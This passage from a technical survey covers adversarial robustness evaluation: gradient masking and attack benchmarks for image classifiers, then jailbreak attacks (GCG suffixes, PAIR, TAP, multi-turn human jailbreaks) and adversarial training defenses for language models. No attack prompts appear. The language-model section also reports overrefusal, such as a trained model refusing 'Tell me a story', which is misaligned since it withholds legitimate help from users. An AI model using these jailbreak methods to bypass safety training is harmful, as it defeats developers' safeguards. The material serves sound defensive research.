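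More PGD steps and random starts therefore exposed the failure. Logit pairing had passed the transfer attack in the original evaluation, so a transfer attack alone was not enough to expose it. A transfer attack that leaves 46.7% accuracy cannot disprove a claim of 27.9% white-box accuracy, even if the true white-box accuracy is close to zero.

### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, also compares a network's outputs on an image and its altered version. Its loss is

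$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change between $x$ and $x'$. A multi-step attack chooses $x'$ to maximize this change. A higher $\beta$ favors robustness over accuracy on unaltered images. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) builds on TRADES by adding a penalty based on adversarial examples from earlier epochs.

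As with logit pairing, a network can lower the second term either by keeping its predictions stable throughout the budget or by making the attack fail. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs produce networks that make the attack fail, and these networks have much higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. This is more likely with smaller batches, a lower $\beta$, a higher learning rate and more classes, as in CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10. Even with the same settings, one run can produce a network with masked gradients and another can produce one without them.

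To diagnose the cause, the study used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures whether an attack has finished climbing. Suppose PGD stops at $x^k$, where the gradient of the loss is $g$. Then

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (x + \delta - x^k)\cdot g \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| - (x^k - x)\cdot g .$$

The FOSC value is how much more the loss would rise within the budget if it continued along its current slope. Suppose one pixel has a budget of 0.1, and the slope is 3 where the attack stops. If the attack has raised the pixel by the full 0.1, the FOSC value is $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, and the slope predicts no further increase within the budget. If it has raised the pixel by only 0.02, the value is $0.3 - 0.06 = 0.24$, so PGD stopped while the loss was still rising. High values in the affected TRADES runs suggested that the loss surface was too rugged for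 ten PGD steps to maximize the loss.

FOSC can't detect every kind of masking. In the one-pixel staircase model, the gradient is zero, so FOSC is zero even though an error lies within the budget. A low value therefore doesn't show that an attack found the worst case, although a high value does show that it hasn't converged. *Auto-ART* uses FOSC in an automatic screening step and reports that 92% of the flagged configurations had masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed.

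Some unstable TRADES runs recovered without intervention, which suggested a remedy. When the FOSC value rises above a threshold during training, the developer adds Gaussian noise to the input images to push the network out of gradient masking. The study also recommends safer settings, or retraining if the problem appears.

The query-based Square Attack helped expose the masking by causing more errors than ten-step PGD. The study didn't run a transfer attack, which would probably have been less sensitive to masking. On Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks, Square Attack caused fewer errors than white-box attacks, and transfer attacks fell short by about twice as much. If TRADES networks are similar, masking would have to inflate accuracy under PGD about twice as much for a transfer attack to cause more errors than PGD as it would for Square Attack to do so.

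## The most robust published image models

The most robust published image models all rely on adversarial training. Their robustness scores come mainly from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that also revealed gradient masking in some TRADES runs. One of the four queries the model without using its gradients, which provides a check against misleading gradients.

### AutoAttack

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack and attributed inflated robustness scores to badly tuned attacks and to testing with only one kind of attack. AutoAttack therefore fixes every setting in advance and uses four attacks that work differently. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

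Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size as they run. The step size starts at twice the budget. At intervals, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, the attacks halve the step size and return to the best point found so far.

The first version raises the ordinary cross-entropy loss. When a network is very confident, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. The second version therefore uses a loss that does not depend on the size of the network's scores $z_i$:

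$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5 but makes the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this attack, aiming in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

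The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, is query-based. The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack.

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' contest network | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Network with very large scores | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
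| Network with a different training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Network with regularized gradients | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Every attack except PGD with the DLR loss fails badly on at least one network. FAB did not fool k-winners-take-all on any image, and Square Attack missed most of the errors in the fourth network. The combination works because the attacks fail on different networks. Dividing the second network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD effective again, so rounding had caused most of the apparent robustness.

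The same comparison covered 28 CIFAR-10 networks under a per-pixel limit. Square Attack beat the best of the three white-box attacks only on k-winners-take-all, by 11.9 points. It beat PGD with cross-entropy on seven networks, and six of those seven scored more than ten points below their originally reported robustness when tested with AutoAttack. Four of the other 21 also fell that far, so Square Attack's wins over PGD identified many of the inflated scores but not all.

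### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, described a random search. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each stripe's color values by the full budget. At each step it picks a square at a random position and shifts every value in it to one edge of the budget, choosing the direction at random for each color. It then queries the target and computes the margin

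$$f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(\hat{x}),$$

the correct class's score minus the best wrong one. If the margin has shrunk, the attack keeps the change; otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

The filters in a convolutional network read small patches of an image, so a compact block of changed pixels, such as a square, affects a filter's output more than the same number of scattered pixels. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with scattered pixels.

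Square Attack neither computes nor estimates a gradient, and it makes large changes. In the one-pixel staircase model, a gradient attack stays at brightness 0.43 because the loss is flat there. Square Attack would try 0.33 or 0.53 directly and find the error at 0.53.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on digit networks trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defenses with bumpy loss surfaces. One run reduced accuracy to 6.1% and 2.6%, respectively. PGD had needed 10,000 random starts to do about as well. Square Attack also revealed the effect of the thresholding filters in Mądry and colleagues' digit network. With perturbations limited to a length of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

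When Square Attack fails, it is probably because it has run out of useful queries. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 per image. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

### The leaders on CIFAR-10

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. For each model it lists accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if another attack has fooled the model more often. The project invites such attacks to keep developers from simply adapting their defenses to AutoAttack, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

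These were the top five entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026, with Mądry and colleagues' network for comparison.

| Rank | Model | Without attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial training, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Smaller model by the developers of the first | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
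| 4 | Adversarial training, modified architecture | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

The leading model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their method is still recognizably the 2017 form of adversarial training. They made training examples with ten-step PGD and used the TRADES loss. The main changes were a larger network and far more data, with seven generated images for every real one.

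TRADES can produce masked gradients, but these models show little sign of them. Bartoldson and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to be only about one point more accurate under 40-step PGD than under AutoAttack. The gap was much larger in the TRADES runs with masking.

They also trained a range of smaller models to predict how robustness grows with computation. They estimated that robustness levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

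To find out why the limit was below 100%, three members of the team labeled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. They were 25% less accurate on these than on the unaltered versions. Using their labels and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of those, the model and most of the three labelers chose the same wrong class. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

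Three labelers from the research team are a small and not very independent sample. The result is still some evidence against gradient masking, because an attack following useless gradients would be unlikely to turn a photograph into a recognizable picture of something else. For at least some images, the model's gradients seem to point toward features that people use too.

### MeanSparse and other additions

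The second entry shows how masking can inflate a score by a small amount. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the leading model and inserted an extra operation before each activation function. For a feature with value $a$, and with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set, the operation is

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

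They argued that values close to the mean carry little information, so erasing small variations there should hinder an attacker more than it harms the classifier. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%.

Inside the band around the mean, the output is constant, so its slope is zero. Amini and colleagues added the operation after training because a network can't learn through a zero slope. If a feature's values followed a bell curve, setting $\alpha$ to 0.25, one of the values they tried, would make the slope zero for about 20% of them. The other 80% would still pass a gradient, so the operation would weaken attacks but not stop them.

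The MeanSparse paper acknowledged that its method masks the gradient, but argued that the gain in robustness was mostly real because it also appeared in black-box tests and an attack adapted to the new operation reduced robust accuracy only slightly. RobustBench's evaluation contradicts this for the leading model. Under AutoAttack's two PGD attacks combined with BPDA, which substitutes a usable gradient for the missing one, accuracy fell to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the model without MeanSparse. That difference is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but the entire 1.6-point gain disappeared. On the fourth-ranked model, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and BPDA then lowered it to 68.94%.

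A transfer attack revealed a larger overestimate for the sixteenth entry, which adds a neural ODE block, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an adversarially trained model. The entry scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but examples transferred from the original model reduced this to 64.20%, below the original model's own 66.56%. Of the 10,000 test images, 708 had survived all four of AutoAttack's attacks but did not survive the transfer attack. An evaluation can evidently overestimate robustness even when it includes a query attack. Even for k-winners-take-all, whose robustness Square Attack had already shown to be overestimated, accuracy fell further, from 18.50% to 7.40%, when evaluators ran Square Attack 30 more times and PGD once more.

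Across the whole CIFAR-10 leaderboard, other attacks have lowered only five scores to more than 0.13 points below AutoAttack's, and all five belong to models with an unusual component or a combination of networks. For another 11 entries, all conventional networks, the developers had added a further attack to AutoAttack, which lowered the scores by between 0.01 and 0.13 points. Most of the remaining entries show the same number in both columns, which may mean only that nobody has reported a stronger attack.

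### Black-box attacks on ImageNet models

RobustBench reports accuracy under the combined AutoAttack, not under Square Attack alone, so it does not show the gap between white-box and black-box accuracy. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran black-box attacks separately on ImageNet models, with a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 photographs.

They began by running 13 attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one undefended and one with ordinary adversarial training. Nine were transfer attacks from an undefended source model, two used only queries, and two were hybrids that use source models to guide their queries. Against the undefended version, eleven attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images, and the best reached 90%. Against the adversarially trained version, none reached 17%. Running the transfer attacks for five times as many steps raised their success rate on the trained version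 by at most 3.1 percentage points.

They then tested nine robust models from RobustBench (eight, according to the abstract) and added the attack that exploits skip connections. The table gives success rates for five of the models, counting an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Best hybrid attack | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
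| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 2.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% | 1.07% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.26% | 1.14% |

The first three models had ordinary adversarial training. The last two are larger and also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation. Models that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted black-box attacks better too, so Djilani and colleagues suggest that white-box robustness could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness.

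The black-box gaps are all strongly negative. On Swin-L, the strongest black-box attack succeeded 17.3 points less often than AutoAttack. But AutoAttack includes its own run of Square Attack, a black-box attack, and counts every image on which that run succeeds, so this comparison is very unlikely to produce a positive gap even on a model with masked gradients. A fair test would compare Square Attack with only AutoAttack's three gradient attacks.

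The transfer results provide even less evidence about masking. On Swin-L, the best transfer attack found fewer than one in twenty of the errors that AutoAttack found. The third row is the most informative because its source was an undefended network with the same architecture as the target, a kind of source evaluators often try first. Attacks from that source produced errors on under 3% of images, although at least 42% were vulnerable.

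The model that ranked second on RobustBench's ImageNet list did worse against black-box attacks than expected from its white-box score. It mixes the outputs of a robust network and an undefended one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with ordinary adversarial training, which rank far lower. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the attacks exploited its undefended network, since their source models were undefended too.

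Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under the same settings. They generated the adversarial examples on an undefended ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 budget. Against their adversarially trained target, gradient-based attacks succeeded about 40% to 50% of the time.

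These rates look much higher than those on Swin-L but are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success, including those the target would have got wrong anyway. The basic multi-step attack scored 39.7% on this target but only 15.7% on an undefended Swin model, so errors on unaltered images probably account for much of the 39.7%. The improvement from better attacks is more informative. An attack called GRA raised the rate from 15.7% to 70.9% on undefended Swin, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on the adversarially trained target. Ten years of work on transfer had made attacks much stronger, but mostly against undefended models.

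### Robust models as sources

Mądry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that a PGD-trained network was far more vulnerable to adversarial examples from a similarly trained network than to examples from an undefended one. Djilani and colleagues found the same on ImageNet. When they replaced their undefended source models with robust ones, attack success against robust targets rose by about 6.4 points on average.

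The gains on Swin-L were proportionally larger. GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies its source network, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. BASES, a hybrid that uses the target's responses to weight its sources, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, more than Square Attack achieved. Its sources now included Swin-B, a smaller network with the same kind of architecture and training. One reason for the improvement is that the gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust sources than to those of undefended sources, even across different architectures.

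BASES still found fewer than half of the errors that AutoAttack found. Suppose Swin-L had masked its gradients well enough to hide half of those errors, so that white-box attacks succeeded on only 13% of images. BASES would then have trailed the white-box attacks by almost 12 points with undefended sources and by about half a point with robust ones, so a tester would have recorded a negative gap in both cases. A weak transfer attack therefore can't rule out gradient masking, and even a fairly strong one can miss substantial masking.

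Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied the effect of the source more systematically. They trained 36 architectures with a fast form of multi-step adversarial training and compared them with ordinary versions of each. Their transfer tests used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy.

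| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Undefended | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained targets appear to be the more robust group when the sources are undefended, but the less robust group when the sources are adversarially trained. Some of their errors would have occurred without any attack, but those errors can't explain the 35-point difference between the two sources, because the targets were the same.

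Awad and colleagues warn that every robust model a developer publishes gives attackers a better source model for transfer attacks. Evaluators can also download these models for free and use them to run a much harder transfer test.

The two studies disagree about whether attacks on undefended targets work better with robust source models. They did in Awad and colleagues' experiment, but in Djilani and colleagues' experiment robust sources lowered success rates by 35 points on average, with BASES falling from 81.08% to 17.94%. The perturbation budget may explain the difference. A robust source responds little to faint patterns, so an attack on it has to alter larger features, and a budget of 4/255 may be too small for that. The two teams also used different attacks and training methods, which could explain it too.

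### Input diversity

Input diversity, which many transfer attacks include by default, can also strengthen or weaken the attack depending on the source model. It randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step so that the perturbation does not fit one model too closely.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, switched one part of the attack on and off while keeping the rest the same. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and averaged the success rate over four undefended ImageNet targets.

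| Source | Without input diversity | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 65.7% |

The robust source did much better than the undefended one in this test, which also fits the idea that robust sources need a large budget. Input diversity made the robust source 10.3 points worse and reduced its lead from 32 points to 7.

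Jiang and Chen propose that resizing has two effects on the gradient. It averages out noise, which improves transfer, and it shifts the gradient away from the best direction, which harms transfer. An undefended network's gradient is noisy, so the first effect outweighs the second. A robust network's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing mainly shifts it. Jiang and Chen's measurements of gradient noise fit this account, though they present it only as a possible explanation.

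They turned it into a rule that measures how much a source's gradient changes between neighboring points and turns input diversity off if the change is small. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect on seven ImageNet sources not used to develop it. On CIFAR-100 it was right for only three of seven sources, but the effect there was at most 1.5 points.

An evaluator who uses a robust source, as advised, but leaves the default setting on may therefore weaken the attack and overestimate the defense's robustness. Jiang and Chen measured the ImageNet loss on undefended targets, so it may differ in size on robust ones. An evaluator can avoid predicting which version is stronger by running the attack with the setting on and off and counting an image as vulnerable if either succeeds.

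## Adversarially trained language models

In tests on images, white-box and black-box attackers share a perturbation budget. Attackers of language models usually have no such limit, and may reword a harmful request however they like to get a chatbot to carry it out when it should refuse. The success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, according to a human or automated judge. Developers have adapted adversarial training to this problem. A positive black-box gap is much weaker evidence of gradient masking for language models than for image models, because gradient attacks on text can fail even when the gradients are accurate.

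### Searching text with gradients

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Suppose an attacker wants a particular harmful response. The loss $L$ on that response is low when the response is likely, so the attacker tries to lower it. With $g$ as the gradient at the current token's embedding $e_v$, the estimated effect of swapping in another token $w$ is

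$$L(e_w) \approx L(e_v) + g \cdot (e_w - e_v).$$

The gradient estimate of the loss is accurate for small changes to an embedding, but the nearest alternative token may be far away. Suppose embeddings have a single dimension $e$ and the loss is $2 - 0.4e + e^2$. The current token is at 0 and the only alternative is at 1. The gradient estimate is that swapping them will lower the loss from 2 to 1.6, but the swap raises it to 2.6. A small step to 0.2 would lower the loss to 1.96, but no token has that embedding.

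Gradient attacks on text therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then run the model to see which ones help. The standard example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which optimizes a suffix of tokens added to the request. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted 2,565 runs of the model for every 5 gradient computations in one use of GCG.

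Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested gradient-guided attacks on problems known to have a solution. They used brute force to find token sequences that made GPT-2, an early model with no safety training, produce a very unlikely output. The better of two gradient-guided attacks solved 11.1% of these problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Brute force solved all of them by construction, so the 88.9-point gap overstates its advantage, but the gradient-guided attacks still missed most of the solutions on an undefended model.

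The same team attacked Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training. Their text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. They then used PGD to alter the pixels of images given to Mini GPT-4, which feeds images into Vicuna, and this attack succeeded every time. Vicuna's gradients were evidently useful, and the hard part was using them to choose tokens.

Larger comparisons also show positive gaps in models without adversarial training. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on 18 models besides their own adversarially trained one. On ten of the 18, at least one attack that used no gradients from the target succeeded more often than GCG. Against Orca 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 46.0% of requests with suffixes optimized on that model and on 60.1% with suffixes optimized on four other models, a gap of +14.1 points. Orca 2's developers had not trained it specifically for safety or to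 resist attacks.

### Training on prompts, embeddings and activations

Mazeika and colleagues' training method, R2D2, uses attacks made of real text. In each round, they drew eight prompts from a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes, improved the suffixes with five GCG steps against the current model, and trained the model to refuse the resulting prompts. Keeping the suffixes between rounds saved computation, but training a model with 7 billion parameters still took 16 hours on eight processors.

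Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens by perturbing the embeddings directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) - \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i} \; \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta).$$

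In the first expectation, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal and $\hat y$ is a harmful answer. The function $f_\theta$ gives the probability of a response. The attacker shifts the embedding of each token $i$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. The developer then trains the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that shift. The last term uses ordinary conversations $\mathcal{D}_u$ to keep the model from refusing everything.

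An approximate attack takes ten gradient steps and requires 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still gives this reduction in computation as the main argument for continuous training. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, so experiments are needed to determine whether the robustness carries over to prompts.

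Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the model, to its internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD to alter activations at four layers, again pushing the model toward a harmful answer while training it to refuse.

All three methods could in principle reach the degenerate solution found in image models, where the training attack fails but harmful inputs remain. Single-step training on images often collapses, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that a variant of their method gave about as much robustness with one gradient step as with ten, which counts against this failure for embeddings.

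### Gaps before and after training

Mazeika and colleagues compared their R2D2 model with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without adversarial training. Two of the black-box attacks they used, PAIR and TAP, rewrite the request with another language model. AutoDAN evolves prompts from human-written ones.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, white-box | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG suffixes from other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
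| TAP, using the target's replies | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP prompts built on GPT-4 | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Fixed human-written prompts | 66.0% | 13.6% |

The black-box gap is +5.5 points on Zephyr and +55.3 on the R2D2 model. The larger gap may only mean that training on suffixes gave little protection against rewritten requests, although on an image classifier such an increase would strongly suggest masking. All the gradient attacks in the comparison optimized suffixes, so none of them searched the prompts on which TAP succeeded.

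Transferred suffixes might have exposed gradient masking. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) built GCG suffixes on Zephyr and on two adversarially trained versions of it, and none worked on the R2D2 model. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the suffixes from the two trained versions succeeded on only 50% of requests on undefended Zephyr, which carried out 85% of the same requests with no suffix.

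Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, applies embedding perturbations to paraphrased requests as well as to the originals. They tested it and earlier methods on 40 HarmBench requests. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The transferred attacks are the best of nine sets of prompts that they built on three versions of Zephyr.

| Training | Plain request | GCG | Best transferred | PAIR | Human-written | Black-box gap (points) |
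|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 25.0% | 47.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 82.5% | +35.0 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 0.0% | 7.5% | 47.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% | +62.5 |
| LAT (activations) | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% | +25.0 |
| MixAT (paraphrases and embeddings) | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | −20.0 |

PAIR's success rate exceeds GCG's by more on the undefended model than on the LAT model, so the LAT model's gap of +25.0 is not evidence that training masked its gradients. CAT nearly doubled the gap because it greatly reduced GCG's success rate and left PAIR's unchanged. MixAT reversed the gap by training on paraphrases, which resemble PAIR's prompts more than GCG's. The kinds of prompts that each method covers can explain these differences without gradient masking.

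The 47.5% in the transfer column came from TAP prompts built on a CAT-trained Zephyr. The same prompts succeeded on 22.5% of requests to undefended Llama 3, so CAT seems to have made the target more vulnerable in this case. As with images, the most informative source was one trained similarly to the target.

### Prompts that work on many models

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish model-specific prompts, such as GCG suffixes, which exploit one model's quirks, from data-specific prompts, which resemble text that would naturally lead to a harmful response. They suggest that data-specific prompts tend to work on many models because those models learn from much of the same data. Adversarial training on a small, fixed set of requests does not cover most data-specific prompts.

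To cover more of them, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can generate likely prompts for a given response. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on 16 generated prompts per harmful request and adds embedding perturbations. They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set. The random attack in the table tries many random variations of a request.

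| Training | GCG | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | Black-box gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | +60 |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | +84 |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | +85 |
| MixAT with added GCG examples | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | +73 |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | +24 |

On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT reduced the rate at which any attack succeeded from 100% to 18%, while MixAT reduced it to 75% and CAT to 93%. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the generated prompts without embedding perturbations, random variations still succeeded on 88% of requests, so both parts of the method matter.

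These results support the idea that earlier methods had covered too few prompts. They don't settle whether GCG's low success rates reflect real robustness, because training on generated prompts would make those prompts less effective even if the gradients were masked. They also show that a model that resists familiar attacks can still be highly vulnerable to others. Dékány and colleagues had found that at least one of their attacks succeeded on 15% of requests against MixAT with GCG examples. With the generated prompts, on a different test set, the figure was 77%.

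Human attackers can also find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers conversed with defended versions of Llama 3 8B, without access to parameters or probabilities. Against three open-source defenses, including LAT, the testers' success rate on 240 HarmBench requests was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, two of them white-box. But about 92% of the successful conversations took more than one message, and the automated attacks had only one. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two. They also tested only defended models, so their results don't show how much of the difference existed before the defenses were added.

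### What an adequate test needs

Measuring the effect of adversarial training requires running the same attacks, with the same requests and judge, on the model before and after training. Baselines from other papers are not a reliable substitute, because reported success rates differ widely even for the same attack and model. For GCG on Llama 3 8B without adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues report a success rate of 19.7%, Hu and colleagues 39%, and Dékány and colleagues 47.5%. For TAP on the R2D2 model, Mazeika and colleagues report 60.8% and Dékány and colleagues 15.0%. Baselines from other models are also unreliable, because the same defense can have different effects on different models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), paraphrasing incoming prompts lowered attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Mistral 7B success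 was 60% with the defense and 50% without it.

A second baseline, trained to refuse but without perturbations, separates the effect of adversarial training from that of extra refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training alone reduced GCG's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 19.7% to 3.9%, and that adding embedding and activation perturbations reduced it to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with the perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues, by contrast, found no gain in robustness when they fine-tuned a Gemma model without attacks.

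The test also has to include harmless requests, because every attack fails against a model that refuses everything, which leaves no gap between the attacks' success rates. Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, before adversarial training with MixAT and 40.0% afterward. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politer version, so some of its apparent robustness may depend on phrasing.

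Results from small tests are noisy. Dékány and colleagues ran their attacks three times on the same CAT-trained Zephyr, using 40 requests, so each request counted for 2.5 percentage points. PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests, and its lead over GCG was 37.5, 10.0 and zero points. Automated judging also adds errors. Sheshadri and colleagues checked responses by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes their automated judge had counted may have been false.

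Even with all these controls, a growing gap could mean either masked gradients or prompts that training did not cover. Carlini and colleagues' method of testing attacks on problems with known solutions could help distinguish the two. An evaluator could choose harmless sentences that both the trained model and its undefended version produce in response to some known prompt, then run the same gradient attack on both models to search for a prompt that produces each sentence. If the attack fails about equally often on both, the difficulty of searching text is enough to explain its failures. If it fails much more often on the trained model, masking becomes a more likely explanation.

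The evaluator could also run PGD on the embeddings, with no limit on the perturbation. PGD would not have to turn its result into tokens, and a solution would certainly exist because some perturbation produces the known prompt's embeddings. If PGD rarely succeeded on the trained model but usually did on the undefended one, that would be the text equivalent of an unlimited image attack that fails, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of gradient masking.

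## How large a black-box gap indicates obfuscation

The black-box gap is more informative for image classifiers than for language models. For image classifiers, a large positive gap has been a good sign that the gradients mislead the attacker. A small or negative gap is much harder to interpret.

### Gaps and later results

The table lists results from the image cases. Its success rates are error rates, so they include images the model misclassifies even without an attack.

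| Network | White-box success | Best black-box success | Gap (points) | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained per pixel, attacked under a length limit | 12% (PGD) | 63% | +51 | 65% errors with all attacks combined |
| MNIST, FGSM-trained at 0.15, attacked at 0.3 | 10.1% (FGSM) | 38.5% | +28.4 | At 0.4, transfer worked almost as well as on an undefended network |
| ImageNet Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% (Step-LL) | 40.8% | +14.2 | 98.5% errors under a 20-step attack |
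| CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 20% (LS-PGA) | 33% | +13 | Under 8% accuracy left by a query attack |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 95.9% (PGD) | 100% | +4.1 | 96.5% errors under longer PGD |
| MNIST, FGSM-trained and attacked at 0.3 | 0.9% (FGSM) | 1.3% | +0.4 | Similar networks had no robustness to PGD |
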